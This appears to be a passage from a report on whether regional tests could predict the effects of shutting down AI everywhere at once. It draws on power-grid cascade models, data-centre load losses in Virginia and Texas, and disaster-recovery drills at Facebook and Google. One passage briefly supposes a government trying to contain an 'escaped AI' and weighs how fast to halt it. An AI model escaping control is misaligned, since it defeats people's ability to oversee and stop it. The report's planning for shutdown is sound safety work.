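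The same group also tried to calculate the grid's margin, or how much more strain it could have taken before failing. They simulated shutting down wind and solar plants in southern Spain until the voltage reached 120 per cent of normal. By their most restrictive estimate, the grid could lose 1,019 MW at 12:30. It actually lost at least 1,615 MW, and they say the rules required it to withstand a loss of 3,000 MW. At the Carmona substation, the operators' measures against the oscillations had cut the margin from 2,964 MW to 1,268 MW in half an hour.

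Two power companies, Endesa and Iberdrola, paid for this work, and Spain's competition regulator has since opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and the big generating companies. The researchers also had to reconstruct the state of the grid because Red Eléctrica wouldn't share its data. Their exact figures therefore deserve some caution. Measuring the margin is still useful, because a grid could have passed its N-1 check at both noon and 12:30 while its margin fell by more than half.

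Albustami and Taha argue that the blackout's minute-by-minute path was hard to predict but its mechanism was visible beforehand. Their experiments support this distinction. They tried 185 disturbances on four standard test grids, and 55 caused further plants to disconnect in a full simulation. Their quicker screening method flagged all 55 and only five of the other 130. It was much worse at predicting how far a cascade would go. It predicted 264 plant disconnections that did not occur in the full simulation, 258 of them in the later stages of a cascade.

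The screening also needed detailed data, because the voltage that matters is the one at each plant's own relay, which can differ from the voltage on the main grid. With measurements from the main grid alone, the method could not declare any of the 185 disturbances safe.

### Estimating how far failures spread

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and David Newman, who have studied blackouts together for decades, take a more statistical approach. They ask how many further failures each failure causes, rather than which line fails next. They use the branching process, a model that Victorian mathematicians developed to study how family names die out.

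The propagation rate, *r*, is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If *n* parts fail at the start, they cause *nr* further failures on average, those cause *nr*², and so on. For *r* below 1 the sum is:

average total = n + nr + nr² + … = n / (1 − r)

Four initial failures lead to an average of 8 failures in total when *r* is 0.5, 40 when *r* is 0.9, and 80 when *r* is 0.95. As *r* approaches 1, a small error in estimating it therefore causes a large error in the predicted total. Above 1, each round of failures tends to be larger than the last, and the cascade can grow until nothing is left to fail.

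Individual cascades vary widely around these averages. If the number of further failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent events, four initial failures at *r* = 0.9 give an average total of 40 with a standard deviation of 60. Even at *r* = 1.2, where a runaway is possible, a cascade that starts from a single failure dies out by itself 69 per cent of the time.

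Now suppose that withdrawing AI from any one region causes one initial failure, and that *r* is 1.2. A single regional test would probably end in a pass, because the chance that the failure dies out is 0.69. A total halt would cause ten initial failures, and the chance that all ten die out is 0.69 to the tenth power, or about 2 per cent. A rolling test over the ten regions would also produce ten passes only about 2 per cent of the time. Failures in a simple branching process affect each other only as parent and child, so ten regional tests are exactly as hard to pass as one total halt. If society worked like this, the minister would have good reason to rely on ten regional passes.

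Dobson's *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages* (2012) shows how to estimate *r* from records that utilities already keep. It groups a utility's line outages by time. An outage more than an hour after the previous one starts a new cascade. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation, and each generation counts as the offspring of the one before. The estimate of *r* is the number of offspring divided by the total number of outages, since every outage is a possible parent.

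Suppose a utility logs 200 outages, of which 130 started cascades and 70 followed from others. The estimate of *r* is 70/200, or 0.35, even if none of the 200 was part of a major blackout. A planner might see only two or three national blackouts in a career, but an ordinary utility has thousands of small outages. With 10,000 of them and an *r* of 0.35, the random error in the estimate would be about 0.01.

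*Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) applies this data-driven approach to outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the American Northwest. It defends the rough approximation by arguing that leaving cascades out entirely would be worse. One weakness is that the timing of two outages doesn't prove that one caused the other. If a storm knocks down two lines ten minutes apart, the method counts the second outage as caused by the first.

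This is the best case for learning about large failures from small ones, because the model has a clear rule for extrapolating from small to large, and the small failures are plentiful and carefully timed.

### When the propagation rate rises with strain

The rule works only if *r* is the same in large cascades as in small ones, or if it changes in a known pattern. We have good reason to doubt that it stays the same. In another model by Dobson, Carreras and Newman, every component starts with a random load, and each failure adds a fixed amount to all the others. That extra load pushes few components past their limits when the system is lightly loaded, but many when most are already close to their limits. The same equipment can therefore have a low propagation rate on a quiet day and a high one on a busy day. The calculations for Carmona suggest that such a change can happen within half an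 hour.

Suppose each region of the invented country that loses AI has four initial failures, and that *r* is 0.40 when one region is in the test. A regional test then ends with about 7 failures. If *r* stayed at 0.40, a total halt in all ten regions would start with 40 failures and end with about 67. But if *r* rose by 0.06 with each additional region, because relief staff were stretched and neighbours had less time to help, it would be 0.94 with ten regions. The total halt would then end with about 667 failures.

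Tests on two or four regions at once could in principle reveal the rise, since *r* would be 0.46 and 0.58 respectively, but it would be hard to detect in practice. If one regional test produced seven failures, the estimate of *r* would have an error of about 0.5 either way, so it would be compatible with anything from almost no spreading to nearly one new failure for each old one. To distinguish 0.40 from 0.46 with reasonable confidence, the organisers would need about a thousand recorded failures at each level. They could get that many only by counting small failures, such as late deliveries and unanswered calls, and recording what caused each one.

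Coupling between sectors also raises *r*. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the method to model several kinds of failure together, including disconnected lines, isolated substations and customers without power. A simplified version with banks and shops shows why this matters for sectoral tests. Suppose each bank failure causes an average of 0.5 further bank failures and 0.4 shop failures, and each shop failure causes an average of 0.5 further shop failures and 0.4 bank failures.

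If only the banks lose AI, the shops can probably absorb the trouble because their own systems still work. Four initial failures among the banks become 8, and the banks pass the test. The shops do equally well in their own test a month later. When both sectors lose AI together, each failure causes 0.9 others on average across the two sectors, so four initial failures in each sector become 40 in each. The separate tests correctly measured the 0.5 failures that each failure causes in its own sector, but missed the 0.4 it causes in the other sector when both have lost AI.

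### When two networks depend on each other

In the branching model, the average damage grows as *r* approaches 1, which gives a planner some warning. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that gives much less.

They consider two networks, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it. Each node has a partner in the other network. It works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some nodes from the first network disables their partners in the second. This may cut off other nodes in the second network from its main body. Those nodes then fail and disable their partners in the first network, and the process continues until no more nodes fail.

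For large random networks in which nodes have *k* links on average, the share of nodes still working at the end, *S*, satisfies:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

Here *p* is the share of nodes that survived the initial removal. For a single network with no partner, the formula is the same without the square. With four links per node, the two formulas give these results:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
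|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

In a test that removed a tenth of the nodes, the dependent pair would do only three percentage points worse than the single network. With 38 per cent removed, more than a third of the pair's nodes still work. Removing 39 per cent brings down the whole pair but barely changes the single network. If society resembled this model, a country could raise the saturation of its tests step by step, see tolerable results each time, and then collapse at the next step.

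Buldyrev and his co-authors illustrated the model with the blackout that struck almost all of Italy on 28 September 2003. They mapped the Italian power grid beside an internet network used to control it, and described power stations and communications nodes disabling each other in turn. But the blackout is weak evidence for the model, because an ordinary cascade of overloads explains it without a second network. It began when lines bringing power from Switzerland disconnected one after another, and Italy then lost its other links to Europe.

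Other researchers objected that the model leaves out how electricity flows. In a purely topological model, which considers only how nodes are connected, failures pass between neighbours. In a real grid, the current from a failed line spreads over all the remaining paths according to their electrical properties, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of kilometres away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared topological measures with a simulation of power flows for parts of the eastern American grid. They found some similar broad trends but often different estimates of how much damage a particular failure would do, and concluded that relying on topology alone could mislead.

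Failures may still travel step by step along a network different from the one on the engineers' map. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) links components according to how often the failure of one follows the failure of another. On that graph, cascades do spread from neighbour to neighbour. The equivalent for a society without AI would be a map of which organisations cause each other to fail. A list of contracts and data connections would be a poor substitute.

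In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) pointed out that communications links also let operators see a cascade and act to stop it, a benefit missing from Buldyrev's model. When they simulated a power grid with such controls, more coupling to the communications network made the system safer in all but the most extreme of their cases. The newer simulations by Albustami and Taha also show that the size of a cascade can depend heavily on what the connections do. In the worst cascades on three of their test grids, 11, 4 and 17 plants disconnected. With the same connections between plants, the numbers fell to 2, 0 and 1 when the simulated plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, as many already do in Portugal.

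There is little evidence that real infrastructure collapses abruptly, as in Buldyrev's model, but it is a possibility to guard against. Even if test results worsen gradually, the model shows that the result at the next step won't necessarily be only slightly worse.

### From power lines to offices

Some of this carries over to a society that has lost its AI. Work shifts to whoever is still coping, much as current shifts to the remaining lines. This happened on a small scale in San Diego, where hospitals took in patients after a ransomware attack on their neighbours. Organisations also have rules that resemble relay settings. A bank may freeze payments once its unchecked queue reaches a certain length, and a wholesaler may stop giving credit when it can't confirm that customers have paid. Each rule protects the organisation that wrote it, but if the bank's freeze stops pharmacies from paying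 the wholesaler, the two rules together could leave the pharmacies without medicine.

A government could collect these rules without switching anything off, by asking organisations at what point they would stop serving others and who would then be in trouble. ENTSO-E's panel recommended something similar for grids: investigating every unexpected disconnection of a generator during normal operation and correcting faulty settings before they contribute to a blackout. A short AI outage that makes one bank freeze its payments would deserve the same attention, even if the bank recovers within hours.

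The numbers from power grids don't apply to AI shutdowns. Nobody has ten years of timed records of offices failing without AI, so there is no data for estimating *r*. It is also unclear what to count as a failure, because a planning office that answers letters a week late has failed only in part, whereas a power line is either connected or not. An office under pressure can also decide that some of its work is unnecessary, while customers on a grid draw power whether or not the grid can supply it.

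People can also weaken or strengthen the couplings during an emergency. A pharmacist who knows her customers can hand over medicine and collect payment later, so a bank failure doesn't stop patients from getting it. But if customers hear that one bank has frozen payments, they may rush to withdraw cash from another that was coping well. This is more likely when the whole country is without AI than when one county is holding a test.

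Speed is another large difference. The Iberian grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, too fast for anyone to reconnect a reactor by hand. Most trouble between offices would take hours or days to spread, giving managers time to lend staff, relax a rule or telephone a supplier. The exceptions are services that already run on automatic limits, such as card payments and the grid itself. The grid is at particular risk because data centres might all stop drawing power at about the same time, and a sudden loss of demand pushes voltage up. An ENTSO-E panel blamed high voltage for a blackout in North Macedonia as well, Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

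## What would stopping AI everywhere at once do to the power grid?

The data centres that run AI are among the grid's largest customers, so a total halt would cause a sudden drop in demand. Most links between AI and other sectors have never been measured, but some data exist for this one because three times since 2024 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia has led data centres to stop drawing power within a minute or two. The two smaller events each cut demand by roughly 1,500 MW and the largest cut it by about 3,800 MW, so it is possible to check how well the smaller events predicted the largest.

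### Why losing customers can harm a grid

The generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, which should be 60 Hz in North America. When demand suddenly disappears, power stations keep producing the same power for a few seconds. The surplus speeds up the generators, and the frequency rises until automatic controls cut the stations' output. Voltage rises too, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, as they did in Spain before the 2025 blackout. Capacitor banks, which operators connect to hold voltage up when demand is heavy, raise it further until operators or automatic equipment disconnect them.

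A frequency disturbance travels much further than a voltage disturbance. Ting Labs, which has 1.4 million electrical sensors, recorded the rise in frequency from the largest event across the whole Eastern Interconnection, the connected grid that serves most of the eastern United States and Canada. The large voltage swings stayed mostly in Northern Virginia and Maryland. If ten regions on one grid stopped their AI at the same time, their effects on frequency would add up, while high voltage would be worst around the biggest clusters of data centres.

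### The smaller losses of 2024 and 2025

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. After a fault, grid equipment disconnects the line and then tries to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This one didn't, so every attempt caused another fault. Nearby customers had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal, each lasting no more than 66 milliseconds.

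The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, investigated the incident. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that data centres' own equipment had disconnected all of the roughly 1,500 MW of demand that the grid lost. Batteries or flywheels supply these sites when the voltage dips, and most battery systems return the load to the grid almost at once. But at some sites the equipment also counts the dips. A typical setting is three in a minute, after which the site switches to its own generators until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then left the grid for hours.

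The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 1.07 times normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it. NERC judged that neither rise had threatened the grid.

The data centres themselves showed little sign of trouble. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, notes that a site whose batteries take over cleanly has worked as designed. The trouble came from many sites using similar settings on the same evening.

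A similar loss followed in the same area on 17 February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states, puts it at about 1,500 MW. *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025) gives 1,800 MW.

### The second wave of 22 July 2026

The largest loss began when a conductor on another 230-kilovolt line pulled free of its fitting, apparently after badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) presented PJM's figures and a preliminary timeline from Dominion Energy, the local utility.

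| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects and disconnects again |
| 07:56:25–07:56:30 | Each end of the line tries to reconnect and fails |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drop 2,970 MW |
| 07:57:25–07:57:30 | Each end tries once more, then stays disconnected |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drop another 1,099 MW |
| 07:57:40–07:58:14 | Three capacitor banks disconnect |
| 07:59:05–07:59:55 | Two reactors connect to lower the voltage |

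The two waves total 4,069 MW, but Dominion's demand fell by 3,869 MW and PJM's by 3,779 MW, so PJM puts the total drop at about 3,800 MW, more than a fifth of demand in Dominion's area. PJM brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

According to PJM, the voltage rose when the first group of data centres disconnected, and the high voltage then caused the second group to disconnect. Another possible explanation is that the second group was set to tolerate more voltage dips than its neighbours, since it disconnected ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the line. PJM's explanation is more likely, because the 2024 fault also produced six dips and NERC's review describes no comparable second wave. However, the mix of data centres had changed in the two years between the faults.

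Neither smaller event appears to have had a second wave driven by high voltage. The evidence is fairly good for 2024, because NERC traced most of the lasting loss to the third dip and found the voltage manageable. There is little evidence for February 2025, since PJM's public account covers that event in one sentence and could have left out a small second wave.

### Scaling up the 2024 event

The simplest forecast assumes that frequency rises in proportion to the demand lost:

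rise in frequency = 0.047 Hz × (MW lost ÷ 1,500)

For 3,800 MW this gives a rise of 0.119 Hz. The recorded peak was 60.092 Hz, a rise of 0.092 Hz, so the forecast is almost 30 per cent too high. If only the first wave counts, the forecast is 0.093 Hz, within 0.001 Hz of the recorded rise. Dominion's times support counting only the first wave, since they put the second about a minute later, when power stations had already begun to cut their output. PJM's demand chart doesn't, because it reaches its lowest point at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. Until PJM and Dominion reconcile their clocks, the close match may be luck. Either way, the 2024 event was a useful guide to the frequency rise in an event two and a half times as large.

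The formula could not have predicted the second wave. It needs the amount of lost demand as an input, and in 2024 there was no reported loss from high voltage, so scaling up that year's figure would still give zero. Even a planner who knew that the fault would cut demand by 2,970 MW would have missed the next 1,099 MW, which added 37 per cent to the loss.

Suppose some data centres disconnect when voltage reaches 1.10 times normal, and voltage starts at normal and rises in proportion to lost demand. If losing 1,500 MW raises it to 1.07 times normal, losing about 2,140 MW would raise it to 1.10. Tests at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 MW would therefore not trigger a second wave of disconnections. But a planner who also knew the sites' settings could use the voltage readings from those tests to predict how large a loss would trigger one.

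Even the good forecast for frequency depended on neighbouring grids taking PJM's surplus power. Wharton's charts show the flow from PJM to those grids rising from 2,119 MW at 07:56:15 to 5,304 MW at 07:56:45. The increase equals 84 per cent of PJM's lost demand. The neighbours could absorb it because their own demand was normal and their power stations could reduce output slightly. If AI stopped everywhere at once, they would have a surplus of their own and less room for PJM's.

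If ten regions on the eastern grid each lost 1,000 MW of demand at separate times, each loss would raise the frequency by about 0.03 Hz. If all ten lost it at once, the frequency would rise by about 0.31 Hz, more than three times the 2026 peak, assuming the rise stayed proportional to the loss. It might not, because power stations have a minimum output, and one already at its minimum can't cut further without shutting off. The room to cut output is a reserve that all the regions share, like the invented country's pool of relief staff.

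### How much demand can Texas lose?

Texas is a harder case because its grid is largely separate from its neighbours' and much smaller than the eastern one. Owens, who founded an energy-data company, describes eight faults near an industrial site on the Gulf Coast between 2020 and 2023. Each cut demand by only 400 to 700 MW, yet the frequency reached about 60.11 Hz, higher than in Virginia's 3,800 MW event.

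ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, limits the demand that a single fault may remove to 3,200 MW. *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) tested plans for new sites against that limit. It placed about 20,000 MW of large customers in a model of the 2028 grid, then simulated a severe short circuit at 147 points, one at a time. Four groups of sites could each drop between 5,438 and 5,957 MW. The groups' approved capacities add up to about 25,000 MW, more than the 20,000 MW in the model, so some sites must belong to more than one group and the groups' losses can't be added together. No group was yet drawing as much as 3,200 MW, so the danger was not immediate.

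Real events in Texas had given little indication that losses this large were possible. ERCOT's *FAQ* on its earlier studies explains that one fault in West Texas could remove 1,500 to 2,500 MW if every site there ran at its approved level. The largest loss ERCOT had observed among such sites was 432 MW. The sites had been using only about 800 MW at the time, and no recent severe fault had struck the high-voltage network where it would affect many of them.

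The simulations could also be too pessimistic. According to Savalia's commentary, when a site's settings are uncertain, ERCOT tells planners to assume that it will disconnect if voltage stays below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it won't reconnect during the simulation. Many sites may be able to stay connected through deeper or longer voltage drops.

A shutdown order could reach every AI site in the state, while a fault affects only the sites where voltage dips. In a presentation at a February conference held by NERC (2026), ERCOT counted 5,728 MW of large customers already operating. If they were drawing that much power, losing 56 per cent of it at once would reach the 3,200 MW limit. But many of these customers mine cryptocurrency and would keep running during an AI halt.

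### What the regulators have ordered

The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) quotes Mark Christie, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), as warning that the system was "at risk of being crashed from the load side". In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) lists the alert's seven "essential actions" for utilities and grid operators, which include studying the effect of losing many sites at once, recording how data centres behave during faults and setting up direct communication with them. The actions aren't mandatory, but recipients had to answer 33 questions about them by 3 August.

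On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, FERC made NERC's voluntary timetable binding. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) requires a first set of standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for more by 1 March 2027. The first set passed its final ballot in October. It would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, once NERC's board and federal regulators approved it (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

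NERC's first standards will not set a minimum for "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a disturbance, but NERC expects to add one in 2027. PJM's proposal, presented in September in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), would require a large data centre that cut its demand during a voltage dip to return to 90 per cent of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Texas has had a similar rule since August, but it exempts sites that were operating or had approval to start by 14 November 2025. The data centres behind the simulated Texas losses don't meet the new standard.

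Ride-through rules would do little to prevent the initial fall in demand from a total halt, because the chips would have no work even if every site stayed connected. The rules could still prevent some of the further loss of demand by keeping ordinary data centres on the grid as the voltage rose. A limit on how fast a site may change its demand would address a halt more directly. PJM plans to develop one in early 2027.

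### Idle servers and slower shutdowns

In all three Virginia events the data centres moved to their own power supplies and kept computing. From the grid's side, the demand of each site that moved vanished almost completely. A halt would be different. Servers without work still draw some power, and so does their cooling, unless the operators also switch off the buildings. The drop in demand would be:

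demand lost = data-centre demand × share used for AI × (1 − share still drawn when idle)

Dominion's four main clusters of data centres have individual peaks that add up to about 7,340 MW. If AI accounted for half of that and idle servers drew 40 per cent of their usual power, a halt would remove about 2,200 MW, less than the first wave of July 2026. If AI accounted for three-quarters and idle servers drew 20 per cent, it would remove about 4,400 MW, more than both waves together. All four percentages are guesses, but they show how much the answer depends on AI's share of the load and the power that idle servers draw, both of which a data-centre operator could measure in an afternoon.

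A planned halt could also spread the drop over time. PJM needed nine minutes to absorb 3,800 MW, or about 420 MW a minute. At that pace, a region could shed 10,000 MW of AI demand in 24 minutes. A well-prepared operator might go faster, since power stations could start reducing output before the servers shut down. But OpenAI can stop a research job in 35 seconds, about a fortieth of that time, and a government trying to contain an escaped AI might not want to give it 24 minutes. A cyberattack that knocked out the main suppliers would leave no time for a gradual reduction.

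One compromise is to stop the dangerous system at once and ramp down the rest. Another, in principle, is to stop the AI everywhere immediately and give the chips meaningless arithmetic to do, so that demand falls slowly. This would require software that the government trusts and that still controls the machines, and such software may be scarce during an escape. The operators could cut power to the buildings instead, but then the grid would also lose the demand from idle machines.

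### Bringing the load back

Restoring AI could harm the grid in the opposite way, because frequency and voltage fall if thousands of megawatts of demand return faster than power stations can raise their output. NERC saw no serious trouble of this kind in 2024, but warned that how fast large customers reconnect matters as much as how fast power stations start up. Some sites reconnect automatically once the voltage recovers, while others wait for a technician, so even data centre owners may not know how quickly a region's demand would return.

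Restarting AI would strain the grid more after a long halt than a short one. After half an hour, most of the power stations that had supplied the AI data centres would still be running. After a week, operators may have shut some of them down, and large steam plants can take many hours to restart. Data centres would have batteries to recharge and AI companies would have customers waiting, so demand could quickly climb back to its old level. With every region restarting at once, grid operators would need to schedule each site's restart and limit how fast its power use could rise.

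### What to test and what to simulate

A regional test that cuts off AI users may barely affect the grid. If a county in Ohio blocks AI for a day, the servers that usually answer its requests may be in Virginia, where they would keep serving everyone else. The county could learn a lot about how its hospitals cope without AI, but nothing about how the high-voltage grid would respond if those servers stopped.

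To test the grid, the organisers would have to stop data centres in one region. Even then, AI companies might move the work to sites elsewhere, raising demand there. If those sites shared a grid with the test region, the added demand would reduce the surplus power from the shutdown, some of which neighbouring regions would already be absorbing. The organisers would need to block the transfers or at least record them.

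Such a test could measure how much power idle servers draw, how quickly demand falls, how high the local voltage rises and how each site behaves when the AI returns. It could begin with a single building and stop well short of the expected thresholds. It couldn't safely show whether losing 5,000 MW at once would cause another 2,000 MW to disconnect, because that would risk a blackout. The effect also depends on the grid's condition at the time. PJM was serving almost 100,000 MW on that July morning, and many of the power stations running could reduce their output. When ERCOT studied how much demand its grid could lose, it used the real conditions of 2:47 a.m. on 12 March 2024, because there was unusually little room to cut output then.

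Engineers can simulate the loss of every AI site at once, at that hour or a worse one, without endangering anyone. But according to Morgan Lewis, planning studies had failed to predict the losses of data-centre demand that NERC has analysed since 2022. The test measurements would supply much of what those studies lacked, and engineers could check the model against the July 2026 event before simulating anything larger. If the model starts with the loss of 2,970 MW and doesn't produce a second wave, some of its settings are still wrong.

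## What have partial tests of large computer systems caught and missed?

For about two decades, large internet companies have deliberately switched off parts of their own systems to test whether the rest keeps working. Several have also published detailed accounts of their real outages, so outsiders can compare what the tests covered with what later failed. Nobody can yet make that comparison for a society that has shut down its AI.

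### Facebook's storms and the outage of 2021

Facebook ran drills called "storms", in which engineers took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline while the rest of the company carried on. On 4 October 2021 Facebook lost its backbone, the worldwide fibre-optic network that joins its data centres, and its services were unreachable for about six hours.

Facebook explained the next day that, during routine maintenance, a command meant only to check the backbone's capacity had disconnected all of it. A bug had kept an auditing tool from blocking the command. The failure then affected Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where on the internet to find its sites. These servers sit in smaller facilities around the world, and each facility withdraws from the internet if it can't reach the data centres. That rule is sensible when one facility has a bad connection, because users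 can go to another. But when the backbone failed, all the facilities withdrew at once, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

Engineers normally worked on the data centres remotely, but both the usual connection and the emergency one were down. Many of their tools for investigating outages needed DNS, which had also failed. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where security measures against intruders slowed them down.

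The company had never run a storm that took the whole backbone offline. Every region could have passed its storm without revealing that the repair tools depended on the same network as everything else. A rolling AI test could miss a similar dependency if, for example, every region's emergency managers used an AI service in the capital to coordinate their staff.

The storm drills were more useful for the restart. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers had practised raising the load gradually during the drills, and the services came back without another systemwide failure. Facebook credits the drills, though it had an interest in praising its own programme and there is no similar outage without drills for comparison. The claim is plausible because bringing one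 data centre back carefully is much the same job whether or not others are restarting. Getting into a data centre, however, was a different job once the backbone had failed.

Meta (formerly Facebook) has since paid more attention to its recovery tools. Richard (2022) says in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that continuous checks of those tools and the procedures around them have helped.

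### Evacuating a region

Netflix runs on Amazon's cloud and has long rehearsed evacuating an entire cloud region by sending its viewers' requests to other regions. The rehearsals prepare it for problems like the one described in *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015). In September 2015, a brief network disruption hit part of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, at Amazon's US East site, and Netflix was among the customers that had trouble.

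A company can evacuate a region only if its other regions can take the traffic. If it has three equally busy regions, it can evacuate one when each of the others can carry 50 per cent more than usual. To evacuate two, the last region would have to carry three times its usual load. Even a hundred successful evacuations of single regions would not show that one region could carry that much. If all three regions failed, practising evacuations would not help, because no region would be left to take the traffic.

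If a county blocks its local AI servers during a test and its requests quietly go to servers in another state, that would count as leakage. The organisers would learn whether requests can be moved elsewhere, but little about the fallback, because nobody had to use it.

### What Google found by closing the escape routes

Google started its Disaster Recovery Testing programme in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, by Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, describes an early exercise that simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters. The organisers took down a local data centre that housed internal systems. Some teams tried to avoid the outage by moving their services to their own workstations, but this failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters. The loss of the data centre also disrupted login systems, which locked most teams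 out of their workstations. With no work to do, everyone went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the cafés.

A test of the data centre alone would probably have recorded the workstations as a successful fallback. Disconnecting both showed that the workstations were also inside the disaster area. The same exercise revealed that an approvals system moved to another site correctly but was useless there, because everyone who could approve anything was at headquarters.

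Some limits appeared only when more people took part. In Google's first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found the plan, and Google learned that the shared line could hold only 40 callers. The first drill missed this limit because so few people found the plan. An AI shutdown test in one region could easily miss a similar limit if only a dozen local managers needed to call the national crisis line.

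Improvisation can also make a small test look better than it should, because a workaround that might work at one site can't be relied on at fifty. In a simulated power cut, staff at one data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel without their usual approvers. They didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

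Google's drills last three or four days, long enough to show problems that a one-day test would miss. In *Learning to Embrace Failure*, by Robbins, Krishnan and colleagues, Krishnan says that exhaustion becomes obvious by the 72-hour mark. In one drill, the organisers found that the system for paging engineers was inside the facility they had shut down. When they ended the test, thousands of delayed messages arrived at once, and nobody could tell which were about real emergencies.

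Google lets services opt out of a test if their owners already know they would fail. This avoids pointless outages, but the exempt services keep running and other teams can rely on them during the test. A hospital that kept its AI during a county test for safety reasons would likewise make the test easier for the ambulance service. Organisers should record such exemptions as failures, as Google does, and should not conclude that the whole county passed because the remaining services did.

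### Small tests with large effects

A test that disables only a small part of a system can still cause serious disruption. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an experiment in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not use important systems. The engineers stopped the test, but their procedure for reversing it failed because they had never tested it. They restored access by another method within an hour.

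Blocking 1 per cent of the databases exposed a serious hidden dependency, so small tests can find at least some of them. The test is also a reason to check, before switching AI off, that it can be switched back on.

In another Google incident, a small trial missed a fault that had little to do with scale. Google often tries a change on a few machines before releasing it everywhere, a practice called canarying. One new feature passed a thorough canary. Engineers later made a configuration change that combined the feature with a rarely used keyword. They thought the change was low-risk, so they gave it a lighter check and released it worldwide. Almost all of Google's public-facing systems then began to crash repeatedly. The earlier canary could have caught the bug on a few machines if it had included the keyword.

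Recovery did depend on size in a third incident. At Google, faulty automation marked the machines in every small server installation of one type for erasure. Larger installations took over their traffic within an hour, and engineers rebuilt the first small one within three hours of the initial outage. But a fault limited each machine in the rebuilding system to two jobs at a time, and the system couldn't handle thousands of requests at once. Most of the capacity took three days to return. If engineers had tested recovery by erasing and rebuilding one installation, they might have concluded that it takes only a few hours.

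### Planned outages of a single service

Google's Chubby is a lock service, which helps programs on many machines agree on things like which of them is in charge of a task. The global version was so reliable that other teams built services that couldn't work without it. When it failed, those services failed too, often in ways the public noticed.

Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that the company responded by setting an availability target for Chubby. If real failures haven't brought availability down to the target in a given quarter, engineers take the global service offline on purpose. A hypothetical target of 99.99 per cent would mean about 13 minutes of downtime per quarter. Teams that have added an unsafe dependency find out within a few months, while they still remember adding it.

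*SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes a similar exercise with a group of servers that Google provides for testing. Experimental services had come to depend on these servers and then become important. Once a quarter, the servers' owners now send a warning and then block almost everyone for several hours, or until something serious breaks. They identify the services that were using the servers inappropriately and help move those services elsewhere.

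These exercises withdraw one service from all its users, so they reveal dependencies that no regional test would show. A supplier could withdraw one AI model for ten minutes and discover, for instance, which hospitals' rota software relied on it without the managers' knowledge. But because every other service stays on, a program that switches from Chubby to another system during the outage passes, even if it would have nothing to switch to when both were down.

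### When other regions depend on Northern Virginia

Amazon divides its cloud into regions so that trouble in one need not affect the others. On 19 October 2025 that separation proved incomplete. Two automated programs that update DNS records in Northern Virginia interfered with each other, and the address of the region's DynamoDB service was left blank. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) lists the effects in detail. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

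Some of the affected customers were far from Virginia. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, had a defect that made it look up users' groups in a Northern Virginia system. Customers in every region who logged in with a common type of account couldn't run queries until that system recovered. Some customers also had trouble signing in to the AWS control panel for other regions. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

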